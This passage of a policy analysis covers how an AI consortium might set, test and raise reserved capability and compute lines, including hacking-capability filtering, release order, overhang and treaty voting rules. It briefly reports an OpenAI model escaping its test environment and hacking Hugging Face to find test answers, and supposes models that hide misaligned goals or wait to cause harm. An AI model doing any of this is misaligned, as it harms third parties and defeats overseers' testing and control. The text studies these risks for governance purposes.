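The phrase "could lead to" would give a regulator little help, since almost any improvement in reasoning or programming could qualify. The research trait is more specific but sets no numeric threshold. Reason points out that people might dispute whether doubling the pace of research "greatly" accelerates it, while "automate" has no qualifier at all. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that current models can already automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The article concludes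 that the bill would outlaw today's frontier models. That is a fair reading, though people who want to pause advanced development may not see this as a defect. If a reserved line used the same definition, the consortium would take over the leading companies' models on the first day.

The penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which matters for a type line because developers can create an ability without meaning to. If "reckless" has its usual legal meaning, a developer who unintentionally trained a model to hack could go to prison only if they had ignored signs that it was learning to do so.

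The sponsors also want a new federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks or subverting shutdown commands. They assume that a developer can remove one ability from a model and keep the rest.

### Removing one ability from a general model

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights and did not want it to be better at cyberattacks than existing openly available models. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and reward, according to a Reuters report summarized in InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

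Moonshot then tested how often its models could exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

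The filter doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it erased fewer than 10 of the 57 points that the unfiltered version had gained over K3. If a treaty had reserved models that solved more than half of these tasks, K3 would have been legal, and K3.1 Pro would have been far over the line with or without the filter.

The likely explanation is that hacking consists largely of ordinary programming skills. Someone looking for a flaw has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it might fail, write a test and try again. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot gave the new model much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks. Many of those tasks would teach the same skills without mentioning an attack. The released model still scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, so the filter evidently left its programming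 ability largely intact.

However, this was a light filter. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, so the filtering could not remove whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The company also aimed to stay within the range of existing open models, and by its own figures it succeeded. A developer who filtered the data from the start and accepted weaker programming ability could presumably remove more.

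Some abilities should also be easier to remove than hacking. Making a particular pathogen depends partly on rare technical facts, and a developer can leave the documents containing them out of the training data. The ability to do AI research is among the hardest to remove, because it requires programming, mathematics and experimental design, which are most of what people want from an advanced model. It may be impossible, at least with current methods, to build a general model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP that can't meaningfully help with AI research. If so, Forethought's clause would permit large specialized models but, in practice, ban large general ones.

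Outsiders who have the weights can also reverse the removal by training the model on the material the developer left out. Forethought wants the consortium's own models to be secure enough that nobody can realistically make them unsafe, and an open model with filtered training data would not meet that standard. The case for releasing one anyway is that defenders also need to find flaws in their software. InternetUA reports that China's proposed export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware but only restrict exports of tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. A regulator can apply that distinction more easily to a finished tool than to a general model, where the same skills serve both purposes.

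### Combining a test with a compute limit

A test for a particular ability will sometimes be wrong, so a consortium could use a FLOP threshold as a second check. The effect depends on whether the consortium reserves projects that fail either check or only those that fail both.

Suppose outside developers propose 100 projects, 10 of them dangerous and 90 safe. A compute screen catches 9 of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 30 of the safe ones. A capability test catches 8 and wrongly flags 9. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one check makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely, multiplying the rates gives the combined results.

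Reserving a project when either check flags it gives

dangerous projects missed = 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2

safe projects wrongly reserved = 90 × (1 − 2/3 × 0.9) = 36.

Requiring both flags gives

dangerous projects missed = 10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.8

safe projects wrongly reserved = 90 × 1/3 × 0.1 = 3.

The best rule depends on how many wrongly reserved projects the consortium would accept to avoid missing one dangerous project. With these numbers, the "both" rule is best if it would accept fewer than 7.5, the test alone is best between 7.5 and 15, and the "either" rule is best above 15. People who fear that a single mistake could cause human extinction will want the "either" rule, even though it takes 36 of the 90 safe projects away from their developers.

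Errors in the compute screen and the test are unlikely to be independent, though. A small model distilled from a much larger one may pass the screen because its own training used little compute, and pass the test because nobody has yet found the best way to use it. A developer who wants to evade the line will look for such a design. The table shows the result if the errors overlap as much as possible.

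| Rule | Missed, independent errors | Wrongly reserved, independent errors | Missed, full overlap | Wrongly reserved, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute screen alone | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Test alone | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Either flag | 0.2 | 36 | 1 | 30 |
| Both flags | 2.8 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

When the errors of the compute screen and the test overlap fully, the "either" rule misses five times as many dangerous projects as when they are independent, and does no better than the compute screen alone. The "both" rule gives the same results as the test alone.

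The consortium can reduce the number of dangerous projects missed under the "either" rule by assigning its best testers to the projects that pass the compute screen. If the test caught the one dangerous project that the screen had missed, the rule would miss none. This is a lot of work, since 61 of the 100 projects pass the screen. Under the "both" rule, testers need to examine only the 39 that the screen flags.

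Forethought's clause is close to a "both" rule, because a run must exceed 10²⁷ FLOP before anyone asks whether the model can automate research. The US bill is an "either" rule with six tests and no compute screen. If each of the six wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe projects, independently of the others, together they would flag

90 × (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 42

of the 90. A long list of forbidden traits can therefore reserve nearly half of the harmless projects even if every test on it is fairly accurate.

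A compute limit can also stop a training run before there is a model to test. Aguirre's scheme applies a compute cap from the start, then applies stricter deployment rules to systems found to be strong in all three respects.

### Releasing one type at a time

If the line is a list of reserved capability types, the consortium could move it one step by removing a type. Each removal would also eliminate the test for that type and the false alarms it produces. In the last example, going from six traits to three would reduce the number of wrongly reserved projects from 42 to 24.

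None of the four drafts gives an order of release, but a possible sequence, starting with everything above 10²⁷ FLOP reserved, might be:

| Step | What outside developers may now build above 10²⁷ FLOP | What the consortium should establish first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow systems, such as protein or weather models | They fail at general tasks and pass a test for dangers in their own field |
| 2 | General expert models that only answer questions | Added tools and modest further training don't turn them into capable agents |
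| 3 | Agents that carry out long projects, including software work | Important software can withstand the hacking ability that comes with them |
| 4 | Systems that automate AI research | Developers can predict and control the systems that such research would produce |

Hacking has no separate step here because keeping it reserved after releasing advanced programming agents would mean relying on filters, and Kimi's hacking score rose from 33 to 81 percent despite Moonshot's filter. A consortium would do better to release both capabilities together, after using its own models to find and fix flaws.

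The consortium should run the same check before every step. It would build several models with the ability it planned to release, try to keep the other reserved abilities out, and measure how strongly they appeared anyway. If a reserved ability rose sharply in most of the models, the consortium could wait, or release both abilities and prepare for both.

A separate compute cap for each type would make these steps smaller. At step 3, the consortium might allow agents up to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at first and raise the cap after seeing how people used them. Like any compute cap, this one would become less restrictive as algorithms improved, but a mistake about one type would not let everyone train with unlimited compute.

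AI research should come last in the sequence, because outsiders with that ability could use it to develop the other reserved types without the consortium's permission. But the companies already have some of this ability. If a treaty left the models behind Anthropic's 26 percent in use, outside developers would start with part of step 4, and the consortium could reserve only later improvements.

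## How fast to raise the line

A consortium that has chosen the order in which to release capabilities still has to decide when to release them. It could raise its line slightly every day, or hold it for years and then open a whole level at once. Published proposals suggest four kinds of rule for moving the line, based on the date, evidence about safety, the progress of the leading developers, or agreement between governments.

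### A calendar

David Dalrymple, who proposed the weighted count of FLOP, would set two compute limits. Above the lower one, inspectors would have to monitor the training run live. Above the upper one, nobody could train without a special exception, so the upper limit would serve as a reserved line if only a consortium could get exceptions. Both limits would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, to avoid the sudden jump in capabilities that Dalrymple expects if a pause ends all at once. When somebody discovers a way to train with less compute, a board of independent experts could lower the limits quickly.

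He gives no rate. If the limit doubled every year, the daily rise would be

2^(1/365) − 1 ≈ 0.19 percent.

If the line rose tenfold a year, it would rise 0.63 percent a day. A company could calculate years ahead how large a training run would be legal on a given day, and nobody would have to negotiate each increase.

The limit rises by date, regardless of any evidence about safety. If the consortium found that models just above the line deceive their testers, the limit would still rise the next morning, because Dalrymple's procedure for lowering it responds only to gains in efficiency.

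That procedure also gives developers a reason to hide their discoveries. Suppose a company finds a method as valuable as the transformer, which may have cut the compute needed by a factor of 77. If the company publishes, the board should divide the limit by 77, and a limit that doubles every year would take more than six years to return to its old level. The company can avoid that cut by saying nothing, and it then has 77 times the effective compute under the old limit. The board might never learn of smaller improvements. If the limit doubles and ordinary progress triples efficiency each year, outsiders' effective compute would grow sixfold a year.

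### Conditions

A line could instead stay where it is until somebody shows that the next level is safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's conditions for lifting its limits work this way. They include a field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* applies a similar test inside a project, where developers would have to make an affirmative safety case at a formal checkpoint before starting the next stage.

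The conditions for raising the line limit how fast it can rise. If each increment is tenfold and needs a three-year record of solved problems at the level below, raising the line from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP takes at least nine years. It could take far longer, because the problems may not have solutions. Scher and colleagues cite misbehavior by current models, in laboratories and in public use, as evidence that today's training methods don't reliably produce aligned systems. If they are right, the first increment would not happen soon.

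Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says developers will probably have to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different architecture (interview in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, July 2026). Nobody can schedule those halts in advance, so raising the line when conditions are met suits the research he expects better than raising it on fixed dates.

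But a condition only works if the evidence that it has been met is reliable. Kokotajlo warns that a capable, misaligned model might notice that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until hiding no longer matters. The record of solved problems would then look excellent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people who work with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. So a condition can seem to be met when it isn't. It can also fail by never being met, which leaves the consortium with a permanent monopoly.

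### A fixed lag behind the consortium

Under a lag rule, outsiders may build today what the consortium built some fixed time ago. If the consortium's effective compute grows by a factor g each year and the lag is T years, outsiders are behind by a factor of gᵀ. With tenfold growth and an 18-month lag, this is

10^1.5 ≈ 32.

The consortium gets 18 months to study each level before anyone else can work at it, and outsiders know that their turn will come.

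Stating the rule in plain FLOP can make the lag shorter than intended. Suppose the tenfold annual growth consists of a threefold gain in algorithms and a 3.3-fold increase in training compute. If outsiders may use the same number of FLOP as the consortium did 18 months ago, but already know today's methods, they are behind by a factor of only 3.3^1.5, or about 6, which is a little over nine months of growth. To keep the full 18 months, the consortium would have to keep its methods secret for that long or lower the FLOP figure by another factor of about 5.

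Any acceleration inside the consortium also spreads to outsiders. If AI researchers sped up the consortium's progress to a hundredfold a year, the gap would widen to a factor of 1,000, but 18 months later outsiders could start progressing at a hundredfold a year too. The consortium would still have 18 months for each level, but in that time it would have to understand three orders of magnitude of progress instead of one and a half.

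Under a simple lag rule, if the consortium pauses at a dangerous level, the line keeps rising for 18 months and then lets everyone reach that level. Forethought's main argument for a monopoly was that a sole developer can pause without rivals catching up, and the lag rule removes that advantage. The treaty would need a clause that stops the line whenever the consortium stops for safety reasons. The consortium could abuse this clause to keep outsiders from catching up, so someone else should check its reasons.

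A long lag gives more time for testing, but it also means that a few people have much better AI than everyone else, so the right length depends on which danger matters more. The AI Futures Project's list of near-term policies includes limiting the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports this measure, though the essay is otherwise critical of the group's plan.

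### The level already openly available

The frontier can also mean the best model that anyone can download. The United States briefly had a rule of this kind, the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It controlled exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted models whose weights were public, and also closed models less powerful than the best public one, since there is little point in guarding a model if foreigners can download a better one. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

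The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework, just before most of its requirements took effect, so nobody saw how this link worked in practice.

Setting the reserved line at the level of the best open models would have odd effects. If the treaty bound every developer, no one outside the consortium could legally train an open model above the line, so the line would move only if the consortium published one of its own. If one capable country stayed out, its developers would set the line for everyone by publishing their models' weights. Epoch AI's overall capability index put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so a line at the open level would start with a much shorter lag than 18 months.

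Linking the line to open-weight models at least stops a consortium from banning capabilities people already have. The consortium could use this link once, to set the starting level, and then move the line by some other rule.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each type of threshold would catch. They project the total compute available for AI, estimate the share that goes to training, and divide that among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They report medians, with 90 percent ranges for 2028.

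| Threshold | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year's end | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by year's end | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP, total by year's end | 2 | 10 | 27 (9–56) |
| Within tenfold of the largest run, new that year | 15 | 16 | 15 (7–35) |

When Kumar and Manning ran the method on 2020 to 2023, all the actual counts fell within its 90 percent ranges. The medians are probably somewhat low, because the underlying database leaves out less notable models.

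The forecast assumes that companies remain free to train, so it shows roughly how many projects a reserved line would close to outsiders. A line fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP would close more every year. A line at a tenth of the largest training run would close about 15 a year throughout, which would make it easier for a consortium to plan its staffing and for outsiders to tolerate the line. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, roughly the recent rate for leading language models, a tenfold gap puts outsiders 17 months behind it.

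The stable number does not measure danger, though. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a relative line depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute training compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A model that can help build a pathogen is just as dangerous when the consortium has a model ten times larger. A relative line suits abilities that defenders can counter with better models, while a fixed line suits abilities that nobody can counter.

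### A ceiling that governments raise together

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, the United States and China agree on how capable anyone's AI may be. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to stretch what might otherwise be a single year of development over perhaps a decade.

The two countries first locate nearly all AI chips and move them to data centers that both can audit. From the early 2030s, they raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. According to Kokotajlo, AI would have matched top human experts in 2030 without the deal. In the scenario, companies approach that level slowly over several years, reach it in the mid-2030s and stop completely. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, and around 2040 governments trust the results enough to continue. If governments did not trust the results,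 80,000 Hours notes, the plan would allow the pause to continue indefinitely.

Plan A pauses at that level because it doesn't expect guarded data centers to contain a superintelligence. A consortium could adopt the same stopping point for outsiders. Under Plan A, nobody works above the ceiling, so every rise is new to everyone. A reserved line would have the advantage that at least one institution had already built and tested what the next increment permits.

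The scenario doesn't contain a formula for setting the ceiling. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. Such AI would be very valuable, but it would also undermine safety cases based on tests done before release. Chinese regulators think it is fine and American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other, and eventually ban it in both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes this way. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and would accept a better procedure if somebody proposed one.

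Bargaining can also be too slow. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper about a training dataset it used to make its AI more pleasant to use. The model also seems slightly smarter, and the paper is too vague for others to reconstruct the method fully. By the time an American agency with 200 employees raises the matter, European and American companies have copied the method, and no president wants a crisis over it. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way.

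The rules differ most when something unexpected happens:

| Rule | If the consortium's progress speeds up | If members can't agree on the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | No change | Line keeps rising |
| Conditions | No change until the evidence arrives | Line stays |
| Fixed lag | Line rises faster after the lag | Line keeps rising |
| Best open model | No change unless the gains leak or somebody publishes them | Line follows what developers publish |
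| Joint ceiling | Governments have to renegotiate | Ceiling stays |

A compute line that "stays" still permits more capable models each year as algorithms improve.

### Step size and observation time

Whatever moves the line, the consortium needs time to see what outsiders do at each new level. They may need three months to train a model near the limit, and the consortium might want another six months of ordinary use before judging it. If the line rises by a factor g each year and the evidence takes T years to arrive, outsiders may train models beyond the largest ones anybody has observed by a factor of gᵀ. At tenfold a year and nine months,

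10^0.75 ≈ 5.6.

A daily schedule keeps this gap permanently at a factor of 5.6. A stepped line with the same average pace jumps 5.6-fold every nine months. The gap is just as large after each jump but closes before the next, so the consortium can always decide with evidence from the current level. The drawback is a bigger shock on the day of each jump. To keep the gap to a factor of 2 under either method, the line could rise by a factor of at most 2^(1/0.75), or about 2.5, per year.

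Nine months is enough to catch common failures. The interview with Kokotajlo discusses an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a test. Hugging Face could tell an AI was responsible, partly because the attack was so fast. An incident like this would give a consortium a clear reason to delay the next increment.

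Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Suppose 15 outside models operate for a year at a new level without a serious incident. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the highest rate that fits this record at 95 percent confidence is

−ln(0.05) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.2 per model per year,

or one incident for every five years that a model is in use. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 would take about 300 model-years, or 20 years with 15 models. And a model that is waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm would add to the clean record. So observation time can justify an increment only together with the consortium's own tests, in which researchers can look inside the models and deliberately put them in tempting situations.

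Raising the line in smaller steps would help most where abilities appear suddenly, since the consortium would have fewer new models to check when a new ability appeared. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that a project report to its overseers at regular intervals, whenever compute passes a set threshold, and whenever testers detect a worrying ability. The consortium could schedule its reviews of outside development the same way.

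### What accumulates during a hold

Companies keep buying chips while the line is held in place, and if the limit disappears they can use all of them. If the compute available for training grows fourfold a year, a two-year hold creates a 16-fold overhang (4² = 16). A developer that trained at the limit before the hold could use the same share of its chips to do a run 16 times as large the day after the limit ends.

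The fourfold figure is close to Kumar and Manning's median projection of 4.1 for growth in the compute used for AI. Part of that growth comes from shifting existing chips to AI work. In one of their two sources, the total stock of suitable compute grows only 2.25-fold a year, which would give an overhang of about 5 after two years. A ban on larger runs might also discourage companies from buying chips.

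If the line rises during those years, the overhang is smaller. If compute grows by a factor of k each year and the line rises by a factor of r, the possible jump after t years is a factor of (k/r)ᵗ.

| Yearly rise in the line | Possible jump after 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16× | 256× |
| Twofold | 4× | 16× |
| Fourfold | None | None |

The table assumes that developers start at the limit of what their chips allow. If the line were low, they would start far beyond it. GPT-6 Astra's training run may have used around 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a line at 10²⁴ would have an overhang of about 800 on the day governments signed the treaty.

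Raising the line quickly removes the jump in the size of training runs, but it doesn't prevent the faster explosion of AI-driven research that Tom Davidson fears in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The speed of that explosion depends on the total stock of chips, wherever the line had been. The AI Futures Project estimates a fivefold speedup for each tenfold increase in compute, so 16 times the compute would speed up an explosion about sevenfold, and a year of progress would take seven or eight weeks.

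He adds that more companies and countries would have enough chips to start an explosion. A government that thinks a rival could secretly reach superintelligence within a week has a reason to try first, so the overhang makes the pause less stable. How much this matters depends on how high the risk would have been without the plan. Making an uncontrolled explosion faster adds little risk if it is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, but the plan could make things much worse if the risk would have been 10 percent because scarce chips prevented an explosion.

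### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

Plan A proposes making the buildup reversible. The United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the other country. If the deal broke down, the new chips would be destroyed and both countries would return to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

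Davidson doubts that this would work, for three reasons. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, by which time the explosion could be over or the violator could have copied its weights elsewhere. Destroying the data centers could also take too long, especially if the violator had disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops. He worries most that the other government might decide not to destroy them. If the United States cheated, China would have to sacrifice its own data centers, and eventually its chip factories and robots, to stop a rival that was already ahead. China would also end up with a smaller share of the remaining compute. In the scenario, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but if only the protected reserves on both sides were left, it would have only a tenth as much.

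*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out another difference from nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but the warning of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

Davidson's alternative of holding the number of chips fixed while software improves slowly also leaves governments more options. They can add chips later if better software proves too dangerous, but if they started with a chip buildup, they would find it very hard to destroy the chips.

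The replies mostly concern how software would progress in the meantime. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter called software progress much less predictable, since somebody might discover a method that learns from far less data. The commenter also called it harder to govern, since two governments would have to agree on which research is acceptable. Still, *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), by a member of the AI Futures Project, lists a version that mainly limits compute among the scenarios worth writing and says it would be easier to enforce. Another objection is that the speed of an intelligence explosion may matter less than how much people know about alignment when it begins, and that this knowledge should improve during a pause.

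A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement went further than Davidson, proposing to destroy many existing chips and the factories and machines that make them. The commenter estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if few other chips existed.

On these numbers, a consortium would do better to let outsiders' chips grow no faster than the line. If both doubled each year, training runs would not jump in size, and the chip stock would be 4 times as large after two years instead of 16 times. By the same estimate, a stock of that size would speed up an explosion by a factor of about 2.6 instead of seven.

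### The cost of waiting

Raising the line slowly gives hidden projects more time. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, started a year before the deal, could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting clear evidence. A reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. All these figures assume strong enforcement, but they suggest that holding the line for two or three years would add little risk from hidden projects.

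Treaty collapse is probably the more urgent problem. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A supplement to Plan A puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 percent. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of failure is

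1 − 0.5^(2/10) ≈ 13 percent

after two years and 24 percent after four. With a fixed line, the possible jump grows from 16-fold to 256-fold over the same period. The second pair of years is therefore much more dangerous than the first, because a similar risk of collapse would come with a far larger overhang.

The lost benefits are harder to measure. Advanced AI might cure diseases or help prevent pandemics and wars, and Astral Codex Ten argues that the longer people delay it, the larger these other dangers become relative to the danger from AI. But a reserved line needn't stop anyone from using existing models. A Semafor column says that current AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, and Kokotajlo expects that even if AI were frozen today, it would still bring changes as large as the internet's over 20 years.

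A general pause may also waste time if researchers can study only weak models whose problems differ from those of stronger ones. One Plan A author personally guesses that a well-run ten-year slowdown has a 95 percent chance of leading to a great future, but that one relying on crude compute caps with no exception for safety research has only a 50 percent chance. The gap between these guesses is a reason to prefer a reserved line to a general cap, because a reserved line lets the consortium study stronger models while outsiders wait.

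That means a consortium loses less by waiting than the rest of the world does, and it could easily wait too long. Fixed review dates would help. At each review, the consortium would have to either raise the line, by no more than the lag rule allows, or publish the specific evidence against raising it. A review every nine to twelve months would leave time to observe the effects of the previous increase.

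Limiting chips also has a drawback, because Semafor's optimism about existing models depends on building more data centers to run them. A partial solution would be hardware that can run approved models but not train new ones. 80,000 Hours lists conversion kits for this purpose among the tools engineers could develop now. If the kits work, outsiders' supply of such chips could grow faster than the line rises without adding much to the training overhang. But good enough models running on these chips can still do AI research, so the consortium would also have to control which models the chips run.

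## Who decides each increment

Someone needs the authority to change the number, whatever rule sets the pace. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft gives that authority to two governments, which have to agree. Forethought gives it to shareholders, and Dalrymple gives much of it to a board of experts.

### Two governments with vetoes

The MIRI draft sets up a technical body, led by a Director-General, under an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The technical body proposes changes to the FLOP thresholds, and either council member can veto them. The council can make its own decisions only by consensus, so the thresholds stay the same if the members disagree.

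In an emergency, the Director-General can act alone. If waiting would pose a security risk, a new threshold can apply immediately, but it lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. At threefold progress a year, algorithms improve in that time by a factor of

3^(30/365) ≈ 1.09,

so the emergency power is of little use against ordinary erosion. It is meant for sudden jumps, but those last longer than thirty days. Suppose a new method makes training ten times as efficient, and the Director-General divides the limit by ten. If companies in one member state already use the method, their government only has to withhold approval, and they get the whole gain back on the thirty-first day. The draft doesn't say whether the Director-General could then issue a new order.

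An emergency cut would also apply to training runs already in progress. Under the draft, a state that discovers a run above the threshold has to halt it until the technical body lets it resume. The draft also presumes that unauthorized training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, and other states may stop such work by force as a last resort. A developer could therefore be in serious violation a day after starting a legal run. A consortium would need a transition rule, such as letting the developer stop at the latest checkpoint without penalty.

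States outside the council have very little say. They can recommend amendments, which the council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. The council may invite some of them to join its debates, but not to vote. A state that objects to the line can leave after 12 months' notice, but it first has to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can respond quickly, and they say the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its thresholds. But consensus makes the thresholds just as hard to tighten, and the council will mostly need to tighten them as long as algorithms keep improving.

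### Votes in proportion to shares

Under Forethought's treaty, the organization may change the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold as algorithms improve and as people learn more about what AI can do. Members vote in proportion to their equity. Major decisions require two thirds of the votes and all others a simple majority. The list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, which company builds it and whether to amend the treaty. It doesn't include changing the threshold or approving a member's request to train above it.

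The United States gets 52 percent of the equity, so it could raise or lower the line alone. It could also approve a run above the line by an American company, provided the company accepted oversight to verify that the model wasn't learning to automate AI research. The other members have at most 48 percent between them and could do none of this without the United States. The treaty expressly lets the organization set the threshold, so changing it would not require an amendment.

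Adding the threshold to the list of major decisions might not help, because some of the equity carries no votes. The eight other founding members together get 15 percent, all countries in good standing share 10 percent, and newcomers can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies may buy shares but can't vote them. It is also unclear whether the 10 percent carries votes, since board seats go to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment, and countries receive these shares for free.

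| Which shares can vote | US share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All of them, because countries buy the whole 23 percent | 52% |
| All except the 10 percent for countries in good standing | 58% |
| All except the 23 percent, because it is unsold or companies own it | 67.5% |
| Only the founding members' shares | 78% |

In the last two cases, the United States has more than two thirds of the votes and could make even major decisions alone. It would probably start in that position, before newcomers had bought anything.

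In Forethought's summary of the proposal, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty leaves this condition out. There are nine founders, so the United States would need five others to agree. If the treaty included that condition and the threshold were on the list, the United States would keep its veto but could no longer move the line alone.

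Countries that join later are in a weaker position. If every share votes, the founders have 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision. Even if China, which Forethought invites to join, bought all 23 percent on offer and won over every country in good standing, the founders could still outvote them.

### Experts and agencies

Under Dalrymple's rules, the limits rise on schedule without a vote. His expert board votes only on lowering them, though he doesn't say what majority that requires. To allow training above the upper limit, a supermajority of the board must find the safety case convincing and the representatives of every participating state must consent.

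Under these rules, any one state could stop each of a consortium's reserved runs while the limit for outsiders kept rising. A line that began at 10²⁴ FLOP and doubled each year would reach 10²⁷ in about ten years, and if one state refused every exception during that time, the consortium would have no lead left. This would be a good outcome if the consortium's work was too dangerous, but the objecting state might just want to catch up.

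Aguirre proposes that the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips create an international agency. The agency would agree on limits with the signatories, and those limits would become law in each country. It could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if it judged this safe, and Aguirre suggests provable safety guarantees as the standard for raising it. It makes sense to require stronger evidence for raising the cap than for lowering it, since too high a cap could kill people, while too low a cap would cause delay. But the appendixes of Keep the Future Human contain no voting rule, and in one place an international agreement, rather than the agency, would lift the ban above the cap.

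### Procedures already in force

*The role of compute thresholds* recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. Several existing laws have one.

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold without a new law. According to the Commission's *Article 97* page, it must first consult experts chosen by each member state. It then adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Either can object within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. If neither does, the change takes effect. The Commission has this power for five years from August 2024, and the period renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it.

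Silence therefore approves a change in Brussels, whereas an emergency change under the MIRI draft ends if either government doesn't respond. The Commission still hadn't used its power by July 2026, and the consolidated law of July 27, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, keeps the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cited a leaked internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models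 were about to exceed the threshold.

Part of the difficulty may be that the legal test can support either lowering or raising the threshold. The Commission has to amend it when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", taking account of developments such as algorithmic improvements. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but if the law should cover only the most advanced models, the growth of training runs is a reason to raise it. A treaty should state which of these trends its line is supposed to track.

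The Commission can also classify an individual model below the training compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A consortium with a similar power could deal with one unexpectedly capable model without moving the line for everyone.

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update that definition, but only the legislature can change the threshold. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set the threshold by regulation, but the governor vetoed it.

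The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has the strongest international procedure of this kind. Scientific and technical panels assess the evidence at least every four years. A country that wants to adjust the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers must circulate its proposal six months before a meeting. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal with two thirds of those voting, including majorities of both the developing countries that have later deadlines and the other countries. The result binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, without ratification by any parliament.

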